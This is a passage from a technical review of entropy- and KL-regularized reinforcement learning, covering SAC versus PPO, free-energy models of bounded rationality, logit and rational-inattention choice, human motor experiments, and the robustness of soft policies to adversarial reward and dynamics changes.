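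The exact Gibbs policy would still choose the good state about 43% of the time. SAC did worse in practice, because its Gaussian actor centred on the bad half of the range and almost all of its trajectories ended badly. PPO, trained without an entropy bonus, learned the correct choice.

The result depends on λ. Below about 0.87, the extra freedom is worth less than 2 units of reward, and the soft agent prefers the good state. Zhang and colleagues reply that for any λ, one can rescale the rewards to restore the trap. The result also depends on the reference. If the reference already put 90% of its probability on the precise actions in the good state, that state's soft value would be about 0.9 and the trap would disappear.

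They also prove that, for any state in any decision process with continuous actions, one can insert new states between it and its successors so that the soft-optimal policy in that state becomes anything one likes, while the truly optimal policy stays the same. In each new state, some actions continue to the original successor and the rest end the episode. The number of actions of each kind and the final reward determine the new state's soft value. If one does this everywhere, the soft-optimal policy can be as bad as the worst policy in the original problem. The theorem shows that no general guarantee is possible at a fixed temperature, but it doesn't show how often such cases arise in real tasks.

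Zhang and colleagues compared SAC with PPO on six simulated control tasks, with five runs each. PPO did better at steering a fast vehicle onto a track, flying a quadrotor along a path and controlling a four-legged robot. SAC did better on Hopper, on balancing a two-link arm and on getting round a wall. PPO stayed in front of the wall while its policy became less random, which is the premature commitment that entropy is supposed to prevent. Precision matters a lot in the quadrotor task. SAC learned to fly the quadrotor with simplified dynamics but failed with realistic ones, while PPO succeeded.

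SAC and PPO differ in many ways besides entropy, so the most informative test was to change SAC itself. The modified version, SAC-AdaEnt, learns one set of action values with future entropy rewards and another without them. Where the two sets disagree strongly, the actor uses the set without entropy. The table gives average scores, where higher is better, and their standard deviations.

| Method | Vehicle | Quadrotor | Hopper |
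|---|---|---|---|
| SAC, λ = 0.2 | −2,004 ± 868 | −475 ± 245 | 3,484 ± 324 |
| SAC, self-tuned λ | −1,552 ± 637 | −667 ± 233 | 2,572 ± 901 |
| SAC-AdaEnt | −1,250 ± 725 | −248 ± 45 | 3,285 ± 958 |
| Soft Q-learning | −2,715 ± 453 | −6,083 ± 1,632 | 2,998 ± 158 |
| Soft Q-learning with AdaEnt | −2,078 ± 267 | −4,499 ± 864 | 3,116 ± 25 |

The change improved both algorithms on the vehicle and the quadrotor and made little difference to their average scores on Hopper. SAC's vehicle scores vary so much that the improvement there is uncertain, but the quadrotor result is clearer. Tuning λ automatically helped on the vehicle and hurt on the quadrotor, which is unsurprising because a single temperature can't be low only in the states that need precision.

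SAC-AdaEnt keeps the actor's own entropy term throughout but removes the reward for reaching states where acting randomly does little harm. The evidence therefore counts against rewarding future entropy in tasks that require precision, but not against using random actions to learn. Zhang and colleagues don't offer SAC-AdaEnt as a practical algorithm, because reliably comparing the two sets of values becomes unrealistic when actions have many dimensions.

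They also report that SAC does not dominate robotics despite its good benchmark results. Most of the recent work they cite combines imitation of demonstrations with fine-tuning by methods such as PPO, which practitioners favour because it takes less computation, is less sensitive to settings and is easy to customize. PPO limits how far each update moves the policy, so engineers who have dropped the entropy bonus often still restrict change from the previous policy. In theoretical work, *Sharp Sample Complexity of KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2026) studies how much data an agent needs when its objective includes a KL penalty.

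## The penalty as the cost of deliberation: free-energy models of bounded rationality

For Ortega, Braun and Naftali Tishby, the penalty measures the resources an agent uses to deliberate. It applies as long as the agent has too little time or computing power to examine all its options, whereas an entropy term added only to help an agent learn can be removed when training ends. The equations are those of KL control, with the reference Q describing how the agent would choose without deliberating. Ortega and Braun (2012) point out in *Thermodynamics as a theory of decision-making with information processing costs* that the randomness in Todorov's work comes from the passive dynamics of the system, while their agent is random even in a deterministic world because it stops searching before it has found the best option.

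### The regress of reasoning about reasoning

A perfectly rational agent picks the policy π with the highest utility U(π). The obvious way to allow for the cost of thinking is to subtract it, so that the agent picks the policy with the highest U(π) − C(π), where C(π) is the cost of evaluating π. Computer scientists call this metareasoning.

Ortega and colleagues object that U − C is just another utility function, which the agent has to evaluate for every policy. That evaluation itself takes effort, so the agent needs a further level of reasoning to decide how much effort to spend on it, and so on without end. The higher-level problem is also usually harder than the original. If the commuter finds it tiring to compare her three routes, she won't save effort by first working out how tiring each comparison would be.

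They conclude that no agent can take full account of its own limits. They instead propose an agent that tries to maximize U until something interrupts it at a moment it can't foresee. Its algorithm produces a series of provisional answers, each of which maximizes U − C for a different penalty C, and the interruption determines which answer it acts on. Although the agent never weighs utility against cost, an observer can describe it as if it had.

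The free energy is therefore an outside observer's description of the agent's behavior. *The Two Kinds of Free Energy and the Bayesian Revolution* (Gottwald and Braun, 2020) distinguishes such "as if" models from process models, which describe what the agent does while it reasons. It also distinguishes this free energy from the one in Friston's active inference, which measures how far an agent's beliefs and policies deviate from a reference model.

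### The axioms behind the logarithm

Ortega and colleagues model deliberation as a blind search. The agent draws points at random from a set B, which contains everything it would consider, until one of them falls in a smaller target set A. If A makes up a fraction p of B, this takes 1/p draws on average. They then place three requirements on the cost C(A|B) of narrowing B down to A:

- The cost is a continuous function of p alone.
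- Narrowing B down to A costs the same in one step as in two steps through a set in between.
- A smaller p means a higher cost.

Over successive steps the fractions multiply while the costs add, so the cost function f must satisfy f(pq) = f(p) + f(q). Only the logarithm does this:

C(A|B) = −λ log p = λ log(average number of draws).

The commuter habitually takes the track 1% of the time, so the penalty for settling on it is λ log 100, or about 4.6λ. If she first rules out the main road and then the back street, each step carries a penalty of about 2.3λ, which gives the same total.

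The logarithmic form of the cost depends mostly on the additivity requirement, which is open to question. If every draw has the same fixed cost, the expected cost of a search is proportional to 1/p, which meets the other two requirements but is not additive. Finding the track directly takes 100 draws on average. If the commuter can first find the faster routes and then search only among those, she needs an average of 10 draws for each stage, or 20 in all. Additivity rules out any such gain from dividing a search into stages.

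To derive the free energy from this, Ortega and colleagues represent the agent's habits as the set B and its behaviour after deliberation as the subset A, and divide the cost according to which option the agent chooses. The total is the average of the option-specific costs plus λ KL(P||Q). They define an option's utility as a constant minus its specific cost, so minimizing the total cost means maximizing E[U] − λ KL(P||Q).

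This makes utility itself a kind of negative search cost, which is a strong claim. Gottwald and Braun (2019) avoid it in *Bounded Rational Decision-Making from Elementary Computations That Reduce Uncertainty* by treating utility and probability as independent quantities that are linked only when the agent chooses optimally.

Ortega and Braun also give a physical argument for the logarithm. Confining a single molecule to a fraction p of a box's volume at constant temperature T takes work of kT log(1/p), where k is Boltzmann's constant, and gives log(1/p) nats of information about where the molecule is. At room temperature this is about 4 × 10⁻²¹ joules per nat, far too little to explain why people limit their deliberation. Ortega and Braun allow the work per nat to be higher for other devices, such as a coin, a door or a train, so the argument supports the logarithm but doesn't determine λ.

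### Choosing by rejection sampling

Computing the Gibbs policy directly requires the sum Z over all options, which is exactly what a bounded agent can't afford. Ortega and colleagues avoid the sum by using rejection sampling:

1. Draw an option x from Q.
2. Accept it with probability exp((U(x) − U*)/λ), where U* is an aspiration level at least as high as the best utility.
3. If the option is rejected, draw again.

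The first accepted option follows the Gibbs policy exactly, because the chance of drawing and accepting x is proportional to Q(x) exp(U(x)/λ).

Suppose the commuter considers routes as they come to mind, with U* = 3 and λ = 1. She accepts each route with the probability that it is "optimal" in Levine's model, so each draw ends the search with probability 0.067, and she needs about 15 draws on average. At λ = 1/3, the average is about 97. Even at λ = 1, she needs to allow 67 draws to be 99% sure of reaching a decision.

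This makes no sense with three routes, since she could look at each one once. The method is meant for very large sets of options. Ortega and colleagues simulated a choice among one million policies with a uniform reference, using the squares of evenly spaced numbers between 0 and 1 as utilities. At λ = 0.1, the formulas give about 19 draws and an average utility of 0.89, compared with 0.33 for a random choice. A billion policies with the same spread of utilities would need no more draws. The agent can also examine many options in parallel, because it can tell whether one is good enough without knowing about the others.

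The procedure is a probabilistic version of Herbert Simon's satisficing, which means settling for an option that is good enough. However, it relies on a suitable aspiration level U*. If the commuter sets U* to 1 and accepts anything at least that good, she needs only 2.3 draws, but she takes the track on 2% of mornings instead of 15%. If she doesn't know how good the best route is and sets U* to 10 to be safe, she still follows the Gibbs policy but needs about 16,000 draws.

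The sampler also fits poorly with interrupted deliberation, because it stops when it accepts an option, not when time runs out. After five draws, the commuter has only a 29% chance of having accepted anything. An agent that expects interruptions would do better to remember the best option so far. Ortega and Braun analyse this strategy too. In one example, each draw has a value between 1 and 10 and reduces the payoff by 0.02, and the agent should stop after about 35 draws.

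They prove that when m is large, the best of m draws follows nearly the same distribution as a Gibbs policy with λ = 1/m, so they interpret 1/λ as the number of draws. But as m grows, both distributions concentrate on the best option, so the theorem provides little information about short searches. If the commuter keeps the best of three draws, she takes the track 3% of the time, compared with 97% under the Gibbs policy with λ = 1/3.

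Remembering the best option also makes better use of the draws. Taking the best of 15 draws saves the commuter 1.07 minutes on average, while the rejection sampler, which also uses 15 draws on average, saves her 0.63. Even the best of seven draws would save her 0.66 minutes. The Gibbs policy is therefore not optimal for an agent whose deliberation is measured by the number of draws.

### Friendly, indifferent and hostile environments

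Many decisions have several stages, and the environment determines the outcome of some of them. Ortega and colleagues represent such a problem as a tree in which every branching point s has its own temperature λ(s). The soft value of a branching point is then

V(s) = λ(s) log Σ Q(x|s) exp([R(x|s) + V(sx)]/λ(s)),

where R(x|s) is the reward for taking branch x and V(sx) is the value of the point it leads to. Where the agent moves, λ reflects its own limits. Where the environment moves, Q is the agent's belief about what will happen, and λ reflects how far the agent expects the outcome to depart from that belief, and in which direction.

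The inverse temperature 1/λ may be negative here, as may λ_S in the framework of Bhole and colleagues. Suppose the track now saves either six minutes or none, with equal probability.

| Inverse temperature where the environment moves | Attitude of the environment | Value of the track |
|---|---|---|
| +1 | Friendly | 5.31 |
| 0 | Indifferent | 3.00 |
| −1 | Hostile | 0.69 |
| −∞ | Hostile and perfectly rational | 0 |

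At −1, the commuter prefers the back street, which is certain to save a minute. When 1/λ is close to zero, the value is approximately the mean reward plus the variance divided by 2λ, so variance raises the value in a friendly environment and lowers it in a hostile one. Ortega and Braun (2011), in *Information, Utility & Bounded Rationality*, recover several standard decision rules this way. An agent with a very high inverse temperature maximizes expected utility if the environment is indifferent and plans for the worst case if the environment is extremely hostile.

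Their main psychological application is a paradox that Daniel Ellsberg described in 1961. Two boxes each contain 100 black and white balls. The left box has 50 of each, and the player doesn't know the mix in the right one. The player picks a box and wins $100 if a ball drawn from it is black. Most people pick the left box. If the experimenter then says before the draw that white wins instead, most people still pick the left box. No single belief about the right box can explain both choices, because the box can't contain fewer than 50 black balls and also fewer than 50 white ones. Leonard Savage, who formulated subjective expected utility theory, was among those who violated it in this way.

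Ortega and colleagues treat the mix in the right box as a hostile move by the environment, with a uniform prior over the 101 possible mixes. If this move comes after the bet and has an inverse temperature of −1 per $100, the right box is worth about $46 whichever color wins, compared with $50 for the left box. With +1 it is worth about $54, as it might be for someone who trusts the organizer. The model can fit either attitude, but it predicts neither unless something other than the bets determines the sign of the inverse temperature.

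Behaviour alone can't determine the sign of the temperature, because at every branching point of a tree, a change in rewards can offset a switch from a positive temperature to a negative one. Ortega and colleagues note that this makes a cautious agent in a hostile environment equivalent to one that deliberately picks a harmful action and counts on the environment to save it.

### From logit choice to rational inattention

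Economists derived the same formula in a different way. Duncan Luce proposed in 1959 that people choose each option with a probability proportional to some weight. In the 1970s Daniel McFadden showed how exponential weights could arise. He assumed that people always choose the option with the highest utility, but that this utility includes a random term the observer can't see. If the term follows an extreme-value distribution with scale λ, the choice probabilities are proportional to exp(U/λ). This is the logit model, which is the Gibbs policy with a uniform reference.

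In McFadden's model, people are perfectly rational, and their choices look random only because the observer can't see all their tastes. People who deliberate less to save effort could produce the same choice frequencies, so those frequencies alone can't show that λ is a cost of deliberation.

Richard McKelvey and Thomas Palfrey extended logit choice to games in 1995. In a quantal response equilibrium, each player applies logit choice to the expected payoffs, given that the others do the same. Suppose two players each choose heads or tails. The first wins 4 if both choose heads and 1 if both choose tails, while the second wins 1 if their choices differ. In the Nash equilibrium, the first player chooses heads half the time, however large the prize for matching on heads. In the quantal response equilibrium at λ = 1, the first player chooses heads 72% of the time, because the larger prize makes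 heads more attractive. Ortega and Braun note that this model is a special case of theirs, with uniform prior probabilities.

In 2003, Christopher Sims attached the cost to information about the state of the world. In his theory of rational inattention, people decide how closely to observe the world and pay for the mutual information between its state and their action, which measures how much the action reveals about the state. Filip Matějka and Alisdair McKay applied this to choices among discrete options in 2015. The best policy in state w is

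P(x|w) ∝ Q(x) exp(U(x,w)/λ),

where Q(x) is how often the person chooses x overall. This is again the Gibbs policy, but now the reference comes from the person's own behaviour.

### The reference that makes thinking cheapest

Gottwald and Braun derive the same result by optimizing the reference. An agent faces many situations w with known frequencies and has one reference Q for all of them. For a given Q, it should follow the Gibbs policy in each situation. For given policies, the reference with the lowest average divergence is the average policy:

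Q*(x) = Σ p(w) P(x|w).

With this reference, the average KL divergence equals the mutual information between situation and action. The agent can find the optimum by alternating between the two steps, which is called the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm. Communication engineers use it in rate–distortion problems to find the fewest bits that can represent a signal at a given level of distortion. Here the signal is the situation, and the distortion is lost utility.

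Suppose the main road is better on 80% of mornings, the back street is better on the other 20%, and the right choice saves one minute. At λ = 0.5 with a uniform reference, the commuter chooses correctly 88% of the time and processes 0.33 nats per morning. With the best reference, which puts 89% of its probability on the main road, she is still right 88% of the time but processes only 0.14 nats. However, she now takes the back street on only 47% of the mornings when it is better. If λ is above about 0.72, the best reference puts all its probability on the main road, so she always takes it without checking the traffic.

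Gottwald and Braun simulated a larger problem with 20 situations and 20 options, with one right option for each situation. The optimal reference needed less information than a uniform one to achieve the same utility. When information was scarce, the optimal reference covered only the options suited to the most common situations. They also showed that if the agent has to learn how common the situations are, it should use a Bayesian posterior to construct its reference.

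In this view the best reference is a well-adapted habit, and a person who relies on it to save effort may be slow to notice when the world changes. The commuter who has stopped checking the traffic would keep taking the main road even if the back street became better on most mornings, until she optimized her reference again.

### Evidence from human behaviour

Several experiments have measured information use in people. In *Quantifying Motor Task Performance by Bounded Rational Decision Theory* (2018), people reached for targets while the experimenters varied the reaction time allowed and how often each target appeared. With less time, both the expected chance of hitting the target and the estimated amount of information processed fell. When some targets were more common than others, people processed less information and adjusted the variability of their movements to the probability of each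 target, as an agent with a well-adapted reference should.

In *Analyzing Abstraction and Hierarchical Decision-Making in Absolute Identification by Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality* (2019), people classified ellipses by roundness, using 21 intervals made by dividing the scale into 3, 6 and 12 equal parts. If all degrees of roundness are equally common, a perfect answer requires 1.1 nats of information on the coarsest scale and 2.5 on the finest, so people could save effort by answering less precisely. The paper compares each person with an ideal chooser who maximizes utility subject to a cap on the KL divergence.

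*Bounded rational decision-making models suggest capacity-limited concurrent motor planning* (2022) uses the same kind of model to argue that the brain has a limited capacity for planning several movements together. In the experiment, people saw a cue showing where the target might be, and after a delay a second signal revealed the correct location. The task had 40 target locations and 80 movement sequences.

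Payam Piray and Nathaniel Daw applied Todorov's linear equation to the brain in *Linear reinforcement learning in planning, grid fields, and cognitive control* (2021). Let T contain the default transition probabilities among ordinary states, and B those from ordinary states to goals. Solving the linear equation for the desirabilities z of the ordinary states gives

z = D B z_goal, with D = [diag(exp(q/λ)) − T]⁻¹,

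where q contains the state costs. The matrix D is a long-range map that doesn't depend on what the goals are worth. An agent that has stored it can replan for new goals with a single multiplication. The price is a bias toward the default policy, which Piray and Daw connect to habits and to the difficulty of overriding them. Their contribution is a model that links findings from different areas of neuroscience, not a new experiment that tests whether the brain pays by the nat.

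Brain damage provides some indirect evidence for a habitual default. *Understanding dual process cognition via the minimum description length principle* (2024) describes patients with orbitofrontal cortex damage who had trouble navigating to new goals and, when they failed, often went to familiar places instead.

The experiments fit the theory, but other theories also predict that hurried people will make more mistakes and rely more on habit. *From Bayes-optimal to heuristic decision-making in a two-alternative forced choice task* (2022) set a more demanding test by asking whether one model can capture both near-optimal choices and simple heuristics as people's resources vary. Even a model that did so would show only that KL divergence describes behaviour well, not that it measures the work people do when they deliberate.

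### Does KL divergence measure effort?

The rejection sampler makes it possible to compare the divergence with an actual amount of work. From the formulas of Ortega and colleagues,

log(average draws) = KL(P||Q) + (U* − E[U])/λ.

| λ | Average draws | Log of average draws | KL from habit | (U* − E[U])/λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.6 | 0.95 | 0.01 | 0.93 |
| 1 | 15 | 2.70 | 0.33 | 2.37 |
| 1/3 | 97 | 4.57 | 4.35 | 0.23 |
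| Near 0 | 100 | 4.61 | 4.61 | 0 |

At λ = 1, the KL divergence is only about an eighth of the logarithm of the average number of draws. The rest comes from the gap between the commuter's aspiration and what she gets on average. The two measures agree only when she accepts everything or accepts only the best. The theory is consistent, because maximizing the free energy minimizes the logarithm of the draws for a given U*, but the penalty alone doesn't measure the search effort or even its logarithm.

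The KL divergence also does not reflect how much longer a difficult comparison takes. Psychologists often model a choice between two options as a random walk, in which noisy evidence accumulates until it reaches one of two bounds. Ortega and Braun show that this model produces the same choice probabilities as the Gibbs policy, with 1/λ proportional to the time taken. Suppose a person must reach 99% accuracy in two comparisons, one easy and one where the difference between the options is a hundred times smaller. From an even prior, the KL divergence is 0.64 nats in both cases, but the random walk takes 10,000 times as long for the harder comparison.

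Gottwald and Braun offer a more careful defence. They define an elementary computation as a small shift of probability from a less likely option to a more likely one, which reduces uncertainty. When the prior is not uniform, they compare each option's probability with its prior probability. They count any measure that rises with every elementary computation as a possible cost function, so KL divergence is only one of many.

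For a broad class of cost functions, making a decision in one step costs at least as much as making it in stages. KL divergence is, up to a constant factor, the only one for which the two costs are always equal. Suppose one of eight equally likely options is right. Random search with replacement involves seven failed draws on average, and this number can be written as a cost function in the class. If the agent can instead halve the options three times, it expects one failed draw at each stage, or three in all. The total KL divergence is log 8, or three bits, either way.

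On this view, the commuter's 15 draws reflect an inefficient search, and KL divergence might be the minimum cost of any procedure. Gottwald and Braun suggest this cautiously and leave open the conditions under which every cost function would consist of a KL term plus a non-negative remainder. There is also a practical difficulty, since the agent can halve the options only with a test that eliminates many of them at once, as a sorted list provides. Ortega and colleagues motivated their theory with a search for the longest straw in a large, disordered pile, where no such test is available. Finding the longest of a million straws then takes a million measurements, while the KL divergence from a uniform prior is 20 bits.

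A firmer result of theirs is that as λ falls, the Gibbs policy moves away from the reference in a way that raises all of their cost functions, not only KL divergence. The temperature therefore ranks these policies correctly by effort, even if the amounts are wrong. But the result doesn't extend to other policies. The commuter who keeps the best of 15 draws has a divergence of 1.36 nats, four times that of the rejection sampler, for the same average number of draws. Neither policy can be turned into the other by elementary computations, so different cost functions can rank the two differently by effort.

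### Other accounts of bounded optimality

In Stuart Russell and Devika Subramanian's theory of bounded optimality, a designer looks for the program that performs best on a given computer in a given environment. The agent runs that program without asking whether it is worth running, so the regress does not arise for the agent. For the commuter, the best program would probably look at all three routes once and take the track. The free-energy model assigns this a penalty of 4.6 nats, although it takes only three evaluations. Bounded optimality counts the computation actually used, but the best program can be extremely hard to find and may differ between computers.

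Metareasoning is also workable in practice despite the regress objection, because an agent can stop after one level if the higher-level decision takes little computation. Gottwald and Braun mention reinforcement learning systems that first decide whether a situation calls for computationally intensive planning or whether a learned habit that takes little computation will do. That first decision may be imperfect, but it is worthwhile if it saves more computation than it uses.

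Gerd Gigerenzer and Reinhard Selten reject optimization and explain behaviour with a collection of simple heuristics. Gottwald and Braun reply that even a satisficer needs some notion of better and worse options, if only to adjust its aspiration level. They suggest measuring heuristics against the highest utility attainable for each amount of information. This may be the best use of the free energy, since it sets a benchmark without knowledge of the agent's program. Predicting what a particular agent will do still requires measuring its λ, which should fall whenever the agent gets a faster computer or a better search method.

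## The penalty as a hedge: robustness to wrong rewards and wrong dynamics

An agent with unlimited time to deliberate can still be wrong about its task. Its designers may have measured the rewards badly, or the world may change after training. A deterministic policy relies on a single course of action, so one such error can make it fail badly. Eysenbach and Levine (2019), in *If MaxEnt RL is the Answer, What is the Question?*, proposed that a soft policy hedges against these errors. They describe a game in which an imagined adversary sees the agent's policy and then alters the task to make that policy do as badly as possible.

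People who call soft policies robust may mean that these policies cope with small errors in the rewards, with physical disturbances, or with a reward that omits something the designers care about. The first claim has an exact proof, within narrow limits. The second rests mainly on experiments, and neither the proof nor the experiments support the third.

### An adversary who changes the rewards

Take a single decision at λ = 1. The agent knows the rewards r and chooses a policy P. The adversary then replaces r with other rewards r', which must satisfy

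log Σ exp(r(x) − r'(x)) ≤ ε.

The adversary's budget is ε, and the rewards that satisfy the condition form the robust set. Let Δ(x) = r(x) − r'(x) denote the cut in the reward of action x. Large cuts dominate the sum, so the budget mainly restricts those. The adversary can cut one action's reward further by raising the rewards of others.

To find the worst case, let G be the distribution proportional to exp(Δ(x)). Since KL(P||G) is never negative, writing it out gives

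E[Δ] ≤ log Σ exp(Δ(x)) − H(P) ≤ ε − H(P).

The adversary reaches this limit by setting Δ(x) = log P(x) + ε, so the agent's expected reward in the worst case is

E[r] + H(P) − ε.

This is the maximum entropy objective minus a constant, so the Gibbs policy is maximin, meaning that it has the best worst case of any policy, whatever the budget. At other temperatures, the condition becomes λ log Σ exp(Δ(x)/λ) ≤ ε, and the worst case is E[r] + λH(P) − ε.

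The idea comes from statistics. In 2004, Peter Grünwald and Philip Dawid showed that a forecaster who maximizes entropy minimizes the worst-case log loss, and Ziebart's guarantee for predicting a person's behaviour is of the same kind. In 2019, Eysenbach and Levine extended the argument from forecasts to rewards, letting the adversary choose any rewards of the form r(x) − log q(x), where q is a probability distribution. In 2021, they restated the result in *Maximum Entropy RL (Provably) Solves Some Robust RL Problems*, with a budget ε that the adversary can spread over all the states the agent visits.

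Their 2021 theorem states that for some positive ε the worst case equals the maximum entropy objective. The calculation above gives that objective minus ε, so the two are equal only at ε = 0. The discrepancy arises because the proof drops the constant when it replaces the condition with a penalty. Ashlag, Koren and colleagues (2025) keep the constant in *State Entropy Regularization for Robust Reinforcement Learning*.

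The constant doesn't affect which policy is best, but it does affect the guarantee. At ε = 0 the adversary can't lower any reward, because lowering even one would break the condition. The agent is then safe only if every reward is at least as high as it expected. *Your Policy Regularizer is Secretly an Adversary* (Brekelmans, Genewein and colleagues, 2022) makes the same criticism of analyses based on entropy alone.

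### A two-armed bandit

Eysenbach and Levine illustrate the game with a choice between two arms with rewards 2 and 1. If the adversary changes nothing, the sum in the condition is 2, so the robust set contains the original rewards only if ε is at least log 2 (about 0.69). The table uses ε = log 2 and λ = 1.

| Policy | Probability of first arm | Reward if nothing changes | Worst-case reward | The adversary's rewards |
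|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 1.00 | 2.00 | 1.31 | 1.31 and arbitrarily high |
| Soft | 0.73 | 1.73 | 1.62 | 1.62 and 1.62 |
| Uniform | 0.50 | 1.50 | 1.50 | 2 and 1 |

The soft agent gives up 0.27 in the expected case and gains 0.31 in the worst case. The adversary's best reply to the soft policy gives both arms the same reward, so the agent has no reason to shift towards either. Pedro Ortega and Daniel Lee described this indifference for single decisions in 2014, and Brekelmans and colleagues extended it to many steps.

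The guarantee belongs to the random policy, so an agent that switches to its mean action after training gives up the hedge.

The hedge also improves the worst case only slightly. With this budget the adversary can't lower either reward by more than 0.69. If the first arm really pays −10, the true rewards lie far outside the set, and the soft agent earns −7.0 on average. Raising ε to 12 would include these rewards in the set, but the guarantee would fall to −9.7, compared with −10 for the greedy policy. This gap of 0.31 is the same at every budget. In general, for a single decision with n actions, the soft policy's worst case exceeds the greedy one's by at most λ log n, however large the possible errors are.

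### Errors measured against a reference

Brekelmans and colleagues put the reference distribution into the adversary's condition:

Σ Q(x) exp(Δ(x)/λ) ≤ 1.

The worst case is then E[r] − λ KL(P||Q), with no additive constant. The original rewards always satisfy the condition. The most damaging cuts are Δ(x) = λ log[P(x)/Q(x)], so the adversary lowers the reward of actions the agent takes more often than the reference does and raises the reward of actions the agent takes less often.

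With habit as the reference and λ = 1, the commuter is guaranteed her soft value of 0.30 minutes. The adversary changes all three rewards to 0.30, cutting the track from 3 minutes and the back street from 1, and raising the main road from 0. It can cut an action's reward by at most λ log(1/Q(x)), which is 4.6 minutes for the track and only 0.1 for the main road. A non-uniform reference therefore protects most against errors about unfamiliar actions.

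Even so, the adversary must offset each cut with an increase elsewhere. If the commuter overrates the track and is right about everything else, even a small error lies outside this set. Giving the adversary an extra budget ε can cover the error, but it lowers the guarantee by ε.

| Minutes the track really saves | Extra budget needed | Guaranteed average saving | Actual average saving |
|---|---|---|---|
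| 3 | 0 | 0.30 | 0.63 |
| 2 | 0.02 | 0.28 | 0.48 |
| 0 | 0.17 | 0.12 | 0.18 |
| −2 | 0.91 | −0.61 | −0.12 |
| −10 | 8.40 | −8.10 | −1.31 |

An overestimate of one minute has almost no effect on the guarantee. Once the overestimate is well above log 100, or about 4.6 minutes, each further minute lowers the guarantee by nearly a minute.

Brekelmans and colleagues also computed the adversary's choices in a grid world where the agent earned 5 for reaching the goal and lost 1 for stepping in water. In the square next to the goal, the adversary lowered the reward for moving to the goal and raised the reward for moving towards the water. With weak regularization, the adversary could change the rewards only slightly, and the agent behaved almost deterministically.

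Hisham Husain, Kamil Ciosek and Ryota Tomioka showed in 2021 that a policy trained with any convex penalty is robust to some set of reward changes. The same year, Esther Derman, Matthieu Geist and Shie Mannor instead started with the errors a designer wants to guard against and derived the penalty from them. Their method also covers changes in the dynamics, but this requires a second penalty that depends on the agent's value function, so they call their decision processes twice regularized.

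### Does a higher temperature give more protection?

Eysenbach and Levine concluded that raising λ shrinks the set of rewards to which a policy is robust, while Brekelmans and colleagues concluded the opposite. Both conclusions are correct for the sets they describe, and they differ because an entropy bonus differs from a KL penalty by the term λ log n.

In the bandit, raising λ from 1 to 2 increases the maximum entropy objective from 2.31 to 2.95, and fewer rewards are high enough to meet this higher guarantee. Under a KL penalty with a uniform reference, the same change lowers the guaranteed reward from 1.62 to 1.56, so more rewards meet it. The KL account is more useful because a designer worried about errors wants to know what happens when rewards fall.

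As λ approaches zero, the KL condition forbids any cut. As λ grows without limit, it requires only that the average cut under Q be zero or less, so one action can lose a great deal if others gain. An agent at a very high temperature is safe against such changes because it follows the reference and ignores its rewards. Eysenbach and Levine similarly warn that an agent robust to everything may have to do nothing.

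### Known alternatives and hidden goals

If designers can list the reward functions they consider possible, they can construct the hedge deliberately. Eysenbach and Levine (2021) search for a reward function whose robust set contains the whole list, then train a soft policy on that function. They tested this on ten bandit problems, each with five arms and five candidate reward functions. On average, the method achieved 91% of the best possible worst-case reward, compared with 60% for choosing arms uniformly and 56% for choosing the arm with the highest minimum reward. The method isn't exact, because the robust set also includes many reward functions not on the list.

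Their 2019 paper gives another justification for randomness, which involves no adversary. An agent guesses repeatedly until it finds a hidden goal. If goal x has probability p(x) and the agent chooses it with probability π(x) on every attempt, the expected number of attempts is Σ p(x)/π(x). The policy that minimizes this number is proportional to the square root of p, which is the Gibbs policy for the reward ½ log p at λ = 1.

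Suppose a cookie is in the left jar with probability 0.9 and in the right jar with probability 0.1. If an agent can't adapt its choices between attempts, its best policy is to look in the left jar 75% of the time, which takes 1.6 attempts on average. Always looking in the left jar risks never finding the cookie. But an agent that remembers where it has looked would try the left jar first and the right jar second, which takes 1.1 attempts on average. Eysenbach and Levine compare the problem to a physician trying one treatment after another, but a physician would remember which treatments had failed. The argument justifies randomness only for an agent without that ability to adapt.

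### When the dynamics change

The 2021 paper also has a theorem about changes in the dynamics. The adversary replaces the transition probabilities p(s'|s,a) with others, p̃(s'|s,a). Its budget limits the average, over paths under the original dynamics, of

Σ over steps of log Σ p(s'|s,a)/p̃(s'|s,a),

where the inner sum runs over all actions and next states. Making a common transition very rare therefore uses up a lot of budget.

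To get the guarantee, the designer has to train on a pessimistic reward instead of the ordinary one. For an episode of T steps it is

r̄(s,a) = (1/T) log r(s,a) + H(s'|s,a),

where the second term is the entropy of the next state. If J is the maximum entropy objective for r̄ under the original dynamics, the theorem puts the return under any dynamics in the robust set at T exp(J) or more.

The proof rewrites the return under the new dynamics as an average over paths under the old ones, weighting each path by how much more or less likely the new dynamics make it. Taking logarithms turns these weights into terms added to the reward, and the theorem about rewards then applies. The logarithm requires every reward to be positive.

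The missing constant matters more here. For example, suppose a single step has one available action, a reward of 1 and ten equally likely next states. The return is 1 under any dynamics, but the entropy term is log 10, so the stated bound is 10. Multiplying the bound by exp(−ε) corrects it, and Ashlag and colleagues include this factor in their similar bound.

Adding a constant to make all rewards positive also changes the agent's attitude to risk. An agent that maximizes the expected logarithm of reward is indifferent between an even chance of 1 or 4 and a sure reward of 2. If the designer adds 10 to every reward, the agent prefers the gamble.

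In long tasks the entropy terms outweigh the reward. Over 100 steps, earning 100 instead of 1 at every step adds only 4.6 to the objective, while choosing at random between two actions at every step adds 69. An agent trained this way would hardly respond to its rewards. Eysenbach and Levine also acknowledge that computing the pessimistic reward generally requires a good model of the dynamics, and that they have not established how their robust set relates to those normally used in robust control. The theorem is therefore a first step towards explaining why soft policies are robust, but it offers little that a designer can apply directly.

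### Tests with obstacles, shifts and pushes

The experiments in the 2021 paper are stronger evidence about physical disturbances than the theorem is. Eysenbach and Levine trained simulated robots, mostly with soft actor-critic, then changed the task.

| Task | Change after training | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Standard control benchmarks | Different masses | A soft agent with a large entropy coefficient at least matched two methods designed for robustness |
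| Pushing a puck to a goal | New obstacle on the direct route | The soft agent often went round it, while the standard agent almost always hit it |
| Pressing a button | Button nearer or farther away | The soft agent succeeded more often |
| Pushing a puck to a goal | Puck displaced after 20 steps | Only the agent with the largest entropy coefficient coped with large displacements |
| Inserting a peg | Hole moved in the most damaging direction | Both agents coped with small shifts, only the soft agent with 1.5 and 2 cm, and neither with more |
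| Four control benchmarks | Adversarial rewards | Only the soft agent kept a high worst-case reward |

In the obstacle test, both agents ran the same code with entropy coefficients of 0.01 and 0.00001, so the difference between them is due to entropy. The agent with the larger coefficient had learned many routes to the goal, and some were still open. The displaced-puck result also fits the theory, since Eysenbach and Levine show that the adversary's budget is at least as large as the policy's total entropy. A small entropy bonus may help an agent learn without making it noticeably more robust.

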